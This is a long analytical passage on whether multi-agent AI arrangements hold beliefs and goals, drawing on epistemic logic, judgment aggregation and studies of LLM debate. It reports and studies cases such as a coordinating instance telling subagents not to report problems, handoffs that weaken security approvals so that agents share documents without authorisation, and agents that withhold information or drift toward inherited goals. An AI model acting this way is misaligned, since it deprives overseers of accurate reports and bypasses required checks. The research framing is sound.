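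| 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The recall covers this shipment only in world 1. A can't rule out world 2 and B can't rule out world 3, so neither knows that the recall covers the shipment. But the two subagents have distributed knowledge that it does, because world 1 is the only world that neither can rule out. Including the coordinating instance changes nothing, because it can't rule out any of the worlds.

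Both subagents know that the real world isn't world 4, but this isn't common knowledge. For all A knows, the real world is world 2. In that world, B would have read that the shipment comes from another lot and couldn't have ruled out world 4. So A doesn't know that B knows the real world isn't world 4.

### Why distributed knowledge is not yet a belief

The arrangement in variant 1 did not know that the recall covered the shipment, even though its members held the two facts that together imply it. Halpern and Moses show that a group's distributed knowledge is what a single agent would know if it had every member's view at once, and variant 1 contains no such agent. The coordinating instance wrote its answer from its own context, which would have been the same in world 4, where the sale was safe. An interpretationist who ascribed the belief to the arrangement would have wrongly predicted that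 it would withhold the shipment. Someone looking for an internal state would find none with the content "the recall covers this shipment". Nothing in the arrangement can act on what follows from the two facts until a message brings them together.

The definition is also very easy to satisfy. As Halpern and Moses acknowledge, it credits processors with knowledge that they aren't aware of and have done no computation to obtain. Two strangers on different continents have distributed knowledge of everything that follows from combining what each of them knows. Adding members to a group never reduces its distributed knowledge, because a new member can only rule out possible worlds. A hundred instances therefore always know at least as much as any ten of them, so this measure is of little use for predicting how well they will do.

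Beliefs raise a further problem because they can be false. Suppose a third subagent had misread an old list and concluded that the maker had not recalled lot 7. It would consider only worlds 3 and 4 possible, and A rules out both. Since no world would be possible for both subagents, every claim would follow under the definition, including that the shipment is both safe and unsafe. Someone would first have to decide whose belief to set aside.

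Distributed knowledge is still useful for diagnosis, because it means the instances could have reached the right answer by exchanging messages, without reading anything more. Halpern and Moses call the step from distributed knowledge to a member's knowledge "fact discovery". Their example is a deadlock, in which the system as a whole has enough information to show that it is stuck before any processor detects it. An assessor who finds distributed knowledge should look for the information that the instances did not send each other.

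Halpern and Moses add that if processors share a memory, and their knowledge is based on its contents, all the levels of group knowledge become the same. This result doesn't cover variant 2, even though both facts were in shared memory, because what an instance can act on depends on its context, and the coordinating instance never retrieved the notes.

### Messages that may not arrive

Suppose A does report the recall. The coordinating instance now knows about it, but if messages sometimes fail, A doesn't know that the coordinating instance knows. An acknowledgement would let A know, but the coordinating instance wouldn't know whether the acknowledgement had arrived.

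Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two generals who will win only if they attack together, and who communicate by a messenger the enemy may capture. No number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan needed five. The sender of the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it didn't, and four would have been enough. The same reasoning reduces four to three and eventually to none, but with no messages the generals have no plan to attack. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when any message may fail to arrive, messages can't make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them.

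The wholesaler's system can withhold the shipment without common knowledge. The coordinating instance only has to know about the recall and the lot, and nobody has to know that it knows. Common knowledge is necessary when instances must be certain of acting at the same moment or not at all. An assessor therefore shouldn't require it before attributing a shared belief, or hardly any arrangement would count as sharing a belief about something new.

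The lower levels can matter a lot because they affect what an instance can infer from silence. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice has realised that Bob would have said yes the first time if her forehead were clean, and Bob has reasoned the same way. Without the announcement, Alice wouldn't have known that Bob knew there was any mud, so she couldn't have learned anything from his "no".

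Similarly, if the coordinating instance knows that A reports every recall it finds, A's silence is evidence that there is no recall. In variant 4 the coordinating instance had told its subagents not to report problems, so it could infer nothing from their silence.

### Memory, testimony or nothing at all

Clark and Chalmers thought that another person could play the role of Otto's notebook. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might play this role for the other, and even a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. They thought the important conditions were a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility.

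In *From extended mind to collective mind*, the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen (2006) imagines a couple, Olaf and Inga, who have been married for 30 years. Olaf gets lost in his work and forgets his appointments. Inga is always with him, he asks her constantly, and he trusts her answers more than his own memory. He also accepted the information at some point, as when he asked her to remind him of a meeting at four on Thursday. Olaf and Inga thus meet all four of the notebook criteria, and Tollefsen concludes that people occasionally form collective systems that support belief.

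But suppose the dean's office calls while Olaf is out and moves the meeting to Friday. Inga now knows this, but Olaf has neither heard nor accepted it. A subagent's discovery is more like this phone call than like the appointment Olaf asked Inga to remember. The coordinating instance had never come across the recall of lot 7, so it can't have endorsed it. An assessor who drops the criterion of past endorsement, as Clark and Chalmers were willing to consider, has to rely more heavily on the other three. Even then, the information might belong to Olaf without belonging to a group mind. *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* defends the extension of minds to other people in collective tasks but distinguishes this from the idea of a group mind.

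*Transactive memory* is a more modest idea that fits most arrangements better. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term for a system in which people remember who knows what, and can therefore leave the details to one another. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) tested 118 people who had been in a close relationship for at least three months. Couples remembered more than pairs put together in the laboratory when the experimenters let them organise themselves, but less when the experimenters imposed a division of the work. The imposed plan seems to have interfered with the couples' existing arrangement.

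A coordinating instance often has a better directory of who knows what than a married couple, because it gave out the jobs itself. *PerspectiveGap (2026)*, a benchmark for the prompts that a coordinating agent writes, treats those prompts as setting the limits of what each subagent knows at the start. Tollefsen, Dale and Paxton (2013), in *Alignment, Transactive Memory, and Collective Cognitive Systems*, propose transactive memory as an example of group cognition. Yet knowing whom to ask is different from knowing the answer. In variant 1, the coordinating instance may well have believed that A knew whether the maker had recalled lot 7, but it doesn't follow that the coordinating instance believed there was a recall.

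When a report arrives, an instance may treat it as its own memory and act on it without considering where it came from. It may instead treat the report as testimony and consider how A found out and whether anything contradicts it. Or it may ignore the report, so that for practical purposes the information remains unknown to it. To tell which, the assessor can keep the sentence "the maker has recalled lot 7" fixed and change its label from the instance's own earlier note to a subagent's report to an email from a stranger. Another trial might add that A misread two notices last week, which should matter a lot to an instance that treats the report as testimony and very little to one that treats it as memory.

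An instance that accepts testimony does form a belief, just as most of us learn about product recalls from other people. The difference between testimony and memory matters before the report arrives. If an instance routinely treats A's findings as its own memory, there is some case for saying it believes them before it receives them, as we credit Inga with knowing an address she isn't thinking about. If it weighs each report first, it hasn't yet decided whether to believe this one.

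### Groups in which each instance has part of the answer

People are bad at combining what they separately know. In a *hidden-profile* task, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that only one member has. A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience (2026)* summarises, found that groups discussed the facts everyone had far more than the others. These groups also found the right answer significantly less often than groups in which every member had all the facts.

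Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose between three destinations. All four have read that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two places look better. Each agent has also read something the others haven't: one that the river is just below the bridge to West City, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving only North Hill, which people can still reach by a driveway.

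Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarised the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
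| Each agent shared one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option, for two rounds, before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contained everything it had | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they mostly failed to bring them up. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7%, while a single agent with all the facts reached 73.3%. On the same tasks, human groups improved from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, and GPT-4.1 groups improved from 0.8% to 23.3%.

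Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the smaller groups had only seven tasks and the larger groups only five. Li and colleagues also chose most of their tasks because GPT-4.1 agents failed them with partial information and passed with all of it. This selection built in the gap before discussion, but not the agents' failure to close it by talking. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share information more readily.

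Agents show a different weakness when the task makes clear that each has only part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits computations, such as finding the largest number in a list, among 2 to 100 copies of one model. Over 1,620 experiments, the best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time. On the easiest tasks, it scored 88% when near misses counted and 62% when only correct answers did. The researchers conclude that the agents had collected nearly all the information but failed to combine it, though one missing item could also produce a near miss. A shared file system didn't help. DeepSeek succeeded in 32% of cases with it, compared with 40% when agents broadcast messages to everyone.

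The form of a message matters too. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which one agent has seen which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another has seen which one was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent can honestly report only a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Exchanging the connector types settles the question, while exchanging the probabilities adds nothing. Chu and Shen measure the loss as

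Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer Y, S is what all the agents have, P is their probability reports and U is all their private evidence. For the connectors this is one bit minus zero, so the reports lose everything. In a broader test of whether products matched orders, pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and the underlying facts in all 60. A subagent that reported "no problem that I can see with this shipment" could be just as honest and just as unhelpful.

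Asking for the information it needs can help an agent when messages have to be short. In another test, one agent had a table of up to 64 entries and another knew which entry mattered. With 64 tokens for messages, two models answered all 100 questions when the second agent named the entry first, and 74 when the first agent had to choose what to send without knowing which entry mattered. Asking first no longer helped when a compact code fitted the whole table into one message. Even with the complete table, the larger model got 3 of 25 answers wrong when there were 1,024 entries, until Chu and Shen allowed it more reasoning.

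### What gets lost between one instance and the next

Some failures are as simple as variant 1. *SHIELDA (2025)* describes a subagent that discovered a service wanted a phone number as the username but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor kept submitting the wrong details and never asked why they failed. Training may not fix this. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards (2026)* reports that small models ignored their teammates less often after training in collaboration, but a judge still found withheld information in 18.7% of conversations, compared with 18.5% before.

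Even an instance that tries to pass on everything useful can lose a lot. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small text games with hidden rules. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of games without the rules and in 95.8% with a 300-character statement of them. Liu compared one agent that played eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models did worse in the chain, which lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history.

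Liu traced the loss by changing one thing at a time. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most, with a maximum score of five.

| What the next player received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Its own full history (one agent throughout) | 4.24 |
| The full record of other agents' games | 4.29 |
| A note whose writer had read the full record | 3.47 |
| A note whose writer had read only the previous note and played one game | 1.65 |

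Replacing the agent didn't lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered it by 0.82 points, and repeatedly summarising summaries lowered it by another 1.82. Many rules took several games to work out, so the evidence for them was spread over agents that had each seen too little. Together, the observations of the agents in the chain implied the rule, much as A's and B's reading implied that the recall covered the shipment, but any observation left out of a note was lost by the next game. The games are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses in real work would be the same size.

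A handoff can also pass on a fact but weaken the requirement attached to it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that finds a document needs security approval before it is shared. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent acknowledges the gap and sends the document anyway. When the researchers restored the full requirement to such handoffs, agents nearly always recognised it and stopped. Telling agents to check for authorisation also prevented most of the forbidden actions, even though the handoffs were as defective as before. So an assessor can't infer from a correct action that the information got through. For example, the coordinating instance might have received only a remark that there was "some recall activity to follow up", and withheld lot 7 because it is cautious about all shipments.

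### Whether it matters that the instances are copies

If A and the coordinating instance run on the same weights, the argument that they are the same AI, and so know the same things, is roughly right for what they learned in training. Halpern and Moses point out that processors can even have common knowledge because they belong to the same system, as licensed drivers do of what a red light means. For that, however, copies would also have to know that they were copies, and models can't reliably tell which model they are.

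Copies also share dispositions, so we can predict that the coordinating instance would have concluded what A did if it had read what A read. But we can't tell from the weights whether it did. Liu's results fit this well, since a fresh agent did as well as the original with the full record and much worse with only a note. In *Silo-Bench*, most groups failed even though every agent in a group was a copy of the same model.

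Sharing a model can make mistakes harder to catch. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions between agents. In these discussions, teams whose members all used the same model had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from errors, perhaps because the members had the same blind spots. The comparison covers only failed discussions, so it doesn't show which kind of team fails more often. But if A misreads an ambiguous recall notice, a copy that reads the same notice may well misread it too, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent reader's. This also matters when instances vote.

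### A test for another instance's information

The assessor can ask three questions to decide whether A's information also counts as the coordinating instance's. Could the coordinating instance have got the information before it had to answer? Would it have relied on the information without checking it? If someone corrected the information in one place, would the correction reach the other?

Logs of earlier jobs can help assess access if they record whether the coordinating instance asks its subagents what they have found before it answers. Changing the label on a report tests reliance. To test correction, the assessor can reuse the withdrawal notice, showing it only to A in one trial and only to the coordinating instance in another, and each time questioning the instance that did not see it. Correction often fails. In Liu's chains, the two strongest models corrected a wrong statement in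 the next note only 16% and 20% of the time. Pitre and colleagues found that agents kept a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones.

If the information was available but the coordinating instance wouldn't have relied on it, we can say only that the coordinating instance could have found out. If it would have relied on the information but corrections don't pass between the instances, then once A has reported there are two beliefs with a common origin, and one can become false while the other is corrected. If the answer to all three questions is yes across the system's ordinary work, A's information has much the same role as Inga's knowledge of Olaf's appointments, and we have some reason to attribute that information to the larger unit.

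In variant 1, whether the subagents' information counts depends on how the software normally works. If the coordinating instance normally collects its subagents' findings before every answer, accepts them and updates when they are corrected, and a software fault lost its request on this occasion, the case resembles the network fault in variant 2. The arrangement arguably had standing beliefs about the recall and the lot, but did not yet believe that the firm must not sell. If instead the software shuts down each subagent as soon as it finishes, the unreported facts were gone before the coordinating instance answered. In variant 4, the coordinating instance couldn't get the information through its subagents' reports either, because it had told them to leave problems out.

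## When the whole gives an answer that its parts do not hold

In the shipment case, a single instance wrote the answer, so an assessor could ask what that instance believed. In many arrangements, several instances answer the same question and a separate process combines their answers. The result may be an answer that none of them would have given.

### Four ways to combine answers

In a *majority vote*, each instance answers alone and software returns the most common answer. If the answers are numbers or probabilities, software can average them instead. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) also describes votes weighted by each instance's reported confidence. In a *debate*, the instances read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, often with a vote at the end. A *judging instance* reads the others' answers and decides between them. Many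 systems mix these methods. Pitre and colleagues, for example, prompted a judge to check whether all the debaters' answers were equivalent and, if they weren't, prompted a moderator to pick the most likely answer.

A combined answer is harder to attribute when it comes from a vote or an average than when one instance judges the others' answers. A judging instance has its own context and may well believe its verdict, so the answer can easily be attributed to it. In a vote, a few lines of code count the answers, and that code has no beliefs about lot 7.

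### Three premises that pass

Suppose the wholesaler has three instances read all the papers on a shipment. The wholesaler may sell the goods only if the maker has not recalled them, they passed inspection and the warehouse kept them cold. Each instance doubts that a different condition was met.

| | No recall | Passed inspection | Kept cold | Firm may sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
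| Instance 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Instance 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the software counts votes on the conclusion, it reports to the user that the firm may not sell. If it counts votes on each premise and works out what follows, it reports that the firm may sell, which every instance rejects. This differs from distributed knowledge, where the members' information implies something that none of them may have considered, because here all three have considered the claim and think it false.

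The example has the same structure as one in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), in which three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each is willing to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though a majority accepts each premise. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only one finds both.

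Neither way of voting is always more accurate. Suppose each instance judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right answer 72% of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 52%, because an instance votes no if it gets even one premise wrong. If exactly one premise is false, voting on the conclusion correctly blocks the sale 96% of the time, and voting on the premises 92%. A wholesaler who fears selling recalled goods more than losing a sale has some reason to have the instances vote on the conclusion.

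### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that turn the members' judgments into a set of collective judgments, and set three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of judgments the members might have, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it treats the members alike, so it doesn't matter who holds a judgment.
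- *Systematicity*: it decides each claim only from the members' judgments on that claim, and by the same rule for every claim.

No procedure that meets all three can guarantee a rational set of collective judgments. A set is rational, in their sense, if it contains, for each claim at issue, either the claim or its negation, has no contradictions, and includes whatever follows from its contents. The theorem applies to any group of two or more whose questions include two separate claims, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of that conjunction.

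To see why it holds for three instances, suppose instance 1 accepts both "no recall" and "passed inspection", instance 2 accepts only "no recall", and instance 3 accepts only "passed inspection". Then "no recall", "passed inspection" and "not both" have two supporters each. By anonymity and systematicity, the procedure must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, the claims contradict each other. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both" and so must accept "both". But "both" implies "no recall", which the procedure has rejected.

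Every design therefore gives something up.

| Design | What it gives up | Result in the three-premise example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every claim | Guaranteed consistency | Accepts all three premises but rejects the sale |
| Vote on the premises, then derive the conclusion | Systematicity | The firm may sell |
| Vote on the conclusion only | Completeness: no collective view on the premises | The firm may not sell |
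| Judging instance whose verdict replaces the votes | Anonymity | Whatever the judge concludes |
| Debate until the instances agree | Universal domain: it fails if they don't converge | Depends on who persuades whom |
| Accept only what all instances accept | Completeness | The firm may not sell, but no collective view on why |

Debate can avoid the problem without ending in full agreement. List and Pettit describe a case in which the members can line up so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments then match those of the member in the middle. They are consistent because that member is consistent, and an assessor can point to one instance that holds the arrangement's combined view.

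### Averages that do not fit together

Combining numerical estimates can create a similar problem. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the average estimates of 103,000 euros per worker and 30 million workers imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. Using the median (the middle estimate) doesn't solve the problem, because the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion euros while the other two medians imply 2,756 billion.

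Dietrich and List prove that no procedure can meet six conditions in such cases, where three or more quantities constrain one another. Three of the conditions are again universal domain, anonymity and consistent results. The procedure must also be neutral between two rival sets of estimates, set each quantity using only the estimates of that quantity, and leave the result unchanged when a member comes to agree with it. Averaging violates the last condition and doesn't guarantee consistent results. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises if one member then moves from 10 to 15. A member can also pull an average towards its own view by exaggerating, which doesn't work with a median.

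Probabilities show the problem in a form that matters for belief. Suppose one instance gives a 0.9 chance that a shipment will arrive by Thursday and a 0.9 chance that the customer will have paid by then. Another instance gives each event a chance of 0.1. Both treat the events as independent, so they put the chance of both at 0.81 and 0.01. Averaging the forecasts gives 0.5 for each event, but for both events it gives

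(0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, whereas 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The extra 0.16 arises because the same instance gives high probabilities to both events. The averaged figures imply that if the shipment arrives, the chance of payment rises from 0.5 to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Each instance treats arrival and payment as independent, so the average implies a connection that is absent from both instances' estimates.

This can be reasonable. If I don't know which instance to trust, the shipment's arrival is evidence for the optimistic one, so it should make me more confident about the payment. A coordinating instance that had read both forecasts could reasonably believe 0.41 for this reason. Software that only averages the forecasts doesn't use this reasoning. If one program averages the forecasts that both events will happen, and another averages the forecasts for each event separately and multiplies the results,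 the same arrangement will show the user 0.41 on one screen and 0.25 on another.

### Voting and debate among language models

A group's combined answer can be much more or less accurate than its members' individual answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single copy averaged 72% accuracy, a majority vote 77%, and the best form of debate 74%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. On arithmetic, a single copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time and a majority vote 99%, but accuracy was only 43% when a central agent combined the answers over two rounds.

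Choi and colleagues explain debate's small contribution with a mathematical model. Each agent has a running count for every possible answer, adds the answers it hears from its peers, and replies at random in proportion to the counts. Let p be the agent's belief in the correct answer, meaning that answer's share of its counts. If its peers' beliefs average out to the same value, then

E[pₜ | earlier counts] = pₜ₋₁,

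where E is the expected value and t is the round. One debate may move an agent towards the truth and another away from it, but on average its belief stays where it was. The model leaves out arguments, however. Its agents only count answers, while the usual case for debate is that a good reason can outweigh several bad votes.

Discussion seems to help when the members differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) formed groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, first alone and then after discussion. The groups' agreed estimates had a mean squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the members' first estimates. Agreed forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup were also better than averaged ones. Discussion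 did not help groups of three copies of one model, either on the jars or when rating conference papers.

Different models can also make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judging models from seven families made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested panels of three judges on claims with conflicting evidence. On one dataset, the majority took a side on 88.7% of these claims, compared with 84.0% for single judges, but a second dataset showed no such effect. The main cause was a shared bias. But when the judges had more possible verdicts, in 13 of 27 one-sided verdicts two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. The panel's verdict alone would not show that one member had noticed the conflict.

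Debates usually end in agreement, though often on the answer that was already ahead. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), between 94% and 99% of groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by the twelfth round, compared with about 36% when the agents reflected without hearing from each other. A wrong majority is hard to overturn. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong consensus 34.4% of the time, and a weaker version of it only 3.6%. But a debate can lead a group to an answer that no member held at the start. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes one in which all three agents began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one.

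Group discussion can also end in a wrong answer when the model could have reached the right one alone. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) took cases that a model judged correctly when it had all the information, and ran them through a group discussion. The final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them.

Unanimity doesn't show that every member has been persuaded. In the study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, the models mostly kept to the agreed answer when asked again in private. For 82 of the 100 conference papers, their private ratings matched the agreed ones exactly. But private answers are still only statements. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the models instead. They asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer,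 such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model.

Ni and Zou then translated each model's internal activity into the words it was ready to produce, and checked whether the unstated step ("Spain") was among the top 100. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the peers' answer still represented the step behind their original answer more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 85 percentage points in one model and 22 and 24 in two others. In the fourth it was only 3 points, but rose to 25 when the agent couldn't see its original answer. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the representation of the step sometimes brought the original answer back.

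Fewer agents may therefore believe a consensus answer than state it, although Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. An agent might compute "Spain" from the question and still accept its peers' answer. The lack of a trace of an agent's own premise also doesn't show that the agent has been persuaded. When a coordinator simply ordered agents to state a given answer, the trace almost vanished in three of the models, though an order gives an agent no reason to change its mind.

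### Whether the whole has a view of its own

A single vote is poor evidence that an arrangement believes anything. List and Pettit think this is different for a group that has to stay consistent with its earlier judgments. In their example, a political party decides by majority vote in January that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Most members may oppose such cuts, but unless the party is willing to borrow, it must either accept them or reverse an earlier decision. If the party reliably keeps to its earlier decisions, someone who wants to predict its September announcement should look at those decisions instead of polling its members.

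The same can happen with the three instances. Suppose the user asks about the recall on Monday, the inspection on Tuesday and the cold storage on Wednesday, and the software records each majority verdict as settled. On Thursday the arrangement must approve the sale to stay consistent, though all three instances oppose it. If the user had asked about the sale first, the arrangement would have refused, and would later have had to reject a premise that most of its instances accept. Its position depends on the order of the questions as well as on the instances' current views.

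*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that some groups really are agents. List uses the same test for groups as for AI systems. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it is an agent. Firms and states pass this test. A crowd of pedestrians fails it, and so do workers on strike, because we can explain a strike by what each worker wants and does. List accepts that the members' attitudes together determine the group's attitudes. But the group's attitude to a claim isn't determined by the members' attitudes to that claim alone, so a group may hold a view that no member shares.

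List also suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. Both take in information from several sources, and both need to be rational as a whole to work well. But List points out that a company is made up of people who have attitudes of their own, whereas people only design and operate an AI system. In this respect, an arrangement of models is more like a company than like a single model, because its parts may themselves have beliefs.

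On the opposing view, talk of what a group believes is only shorthand for what its members believe. "Microsoft intends to raise profits" would mean that its managers or shareholders intend this. The simplest version of this view has trouble with the three-premise example, because no instance believes that the firm may sell. But a defender can reply that nothing believes it, and that the software has only applied a rule to three other opinions. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an account of how individuals come to coordinate their intentions, drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on evolution.

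Robert Rupert, who doubts that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, has similar doubts about group minds. If the members' mental states and the messages between them already explain what a group does, positing a further state of the group adds nothing to the explanation. This objection is stronger for arrangements of model instances than for companies. Nobody can list everything a company's employees think, so we often have no practical alternative to talking about what the company believes. With an arrangement, an assessor can usually read every vote in the logs and the voting rule in the code.

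An assessor can decide between these views in a particular case by checking what happens to the combined answer afterwards. If the software shows "may sell" to the user, discards it, and polls the instances afresh whenever the question comes up, the votes and the rule are enough to explain what the system does. A belief of the whole is more plausible if the arrangement does three things. It stores the answer and retrieves it when it is relevant. It keeps the answer despite a bad objection but gives it up for a good one, such as a recall notice that the instances had not seen. It also acts on the answer in later work, for instance by booking a lorry and sending an invoice.

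The assessor can test whether bookings depend on the record or on the instances' opinions by changing each separately. In one trial, the assessor changes the record from "may sell" to "may not sell" while the instances' opinions stay the same. In another, the assessor keeps the record but replaces the instances with new ones that hold different opinions. If the later bookings follow the record in both trials, a poll of the instances would predict them badly.

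Rupert still has a reply, because a record does nothing until an instance reads it. If the instance that books the lorry reads "may sell" and accepts it, one part of the arrangement believes that the firm may sell, which is enough to explain the booking. To check, the assessor can give the same papers, without the record, to a fresh copy of the booking instance, and ask the instance that has read the record what it thinks. If both answer that the firm may not sell, but the booking instance books the lorry anyway because it treats the matter as settled, then no instance seems to believe the answer that the arrangement is acting on. An interpretationist then has a good reason to attribute the belief to the whole. Someone who holds the representational standard could point to the record as the state that carries the content, but would have to accept that a state of the arrangement can be held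 in a store.

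## Testing whether a goal belongs to the whole

Behaviour depends on beliefs and goals together, so an assessor who tests for beliefs mostly has to assume the goal. In variant 4 the goal itself is in doubt. The coordinating instance told its subagents not to report problems, and the wholesaler will want to know whether anything in the system was trying to get the sale approved.

### Four kinds of goal

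A *written goal* is text in a memory store. If the wholesaler's task file contains "clear the warehouse by Friday", any instance that reads the file may plan accordingly.

A *delegated goal* is one the coordinating instance gives a subagent, usually in a prompt. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a design for personal AI agents, points out that the subagent interprets this prompt according to its own persona and context. Subagent A might aim to list the month's recall notices in two lines without knowing that a sale depends on them.

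A *trained tendency* comes from the weights. If training rewarded a model for finishing tasks, its instances may lean towards approval in any arrangement that uses the model, whatever the task file says.

A *collective goal* is one that the arrangement pursues but none of its instances does. Suppose the software records how quickly each job closed and reuses the instructions from the fastest ones. Jobs close faster when nobody reports a problem, so after a few weeks the subagents receive only instructions that discourage bad news. The arrangement increasingly approves sales, although no file mentions approving them and no instance is trying to get them approved. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that groups of advanced AI agents, such as fully automated companies, could have motivational states distinct from those of their members. Grinbaum's *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a real case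 in which agents that were supposed to work separately formed a lasting collective with its own projects, and places that collective between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent.

The wholesaler can remove a written goal by editing a file, but removing a trained tendency takes retraining or a different model. Watching the system run won't always show which of the two is causing its behavior, so the assessor has to change something and see what happens.

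### Editing a written goal

When a goal is written in a file, the assessor can change the file, keep everything else the same, and check whether the agent's plans change and whether the agent restores the old goal. Suppose the assessor replaces "clear the warehouse by Friday" with "sell nothing without a current safety certificate". If the plans change to match, the file was governing them. If they don't, the agent may not have reread the file, or the old goal may persist somewhere else, such as in an instance's context.

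In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this. Models managed a simulated share portfolio for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and let the same model continue for 10 more steps. The two goals called for different shares, so no model could satisfy both. GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models reliably switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the Sonnet version that reasons before answering usually switched. Models very rarely compromised between the two goals.

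A model that continues with the old goal isn't necessarily attached to it. Menon and colleagues think the models that failed to switch may not have noticed the edit, or may have given more weight to the earlier conversation. Arike and colleagues, who designed the trading simulation for *Technical Report* (2025), found evidence that agents drift from their goals partly because they copy patterns in their context more as it grows.

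The pattern can also come from another model. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift away from the profit goal for 30 steps and then had other models take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal when they ran the whole simulation themselves, but they continued the drift after taking over. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. If an arrangement's records are full of instances pursuing a goal, the arrangement may therefore pursue it even when no current instruction includes it. The assessor can test for this by giving the edited file to a fresh instance with no history. If the fresh instance follows the new goal and the old instance doesn't, the history is probably sustaining the old goal.

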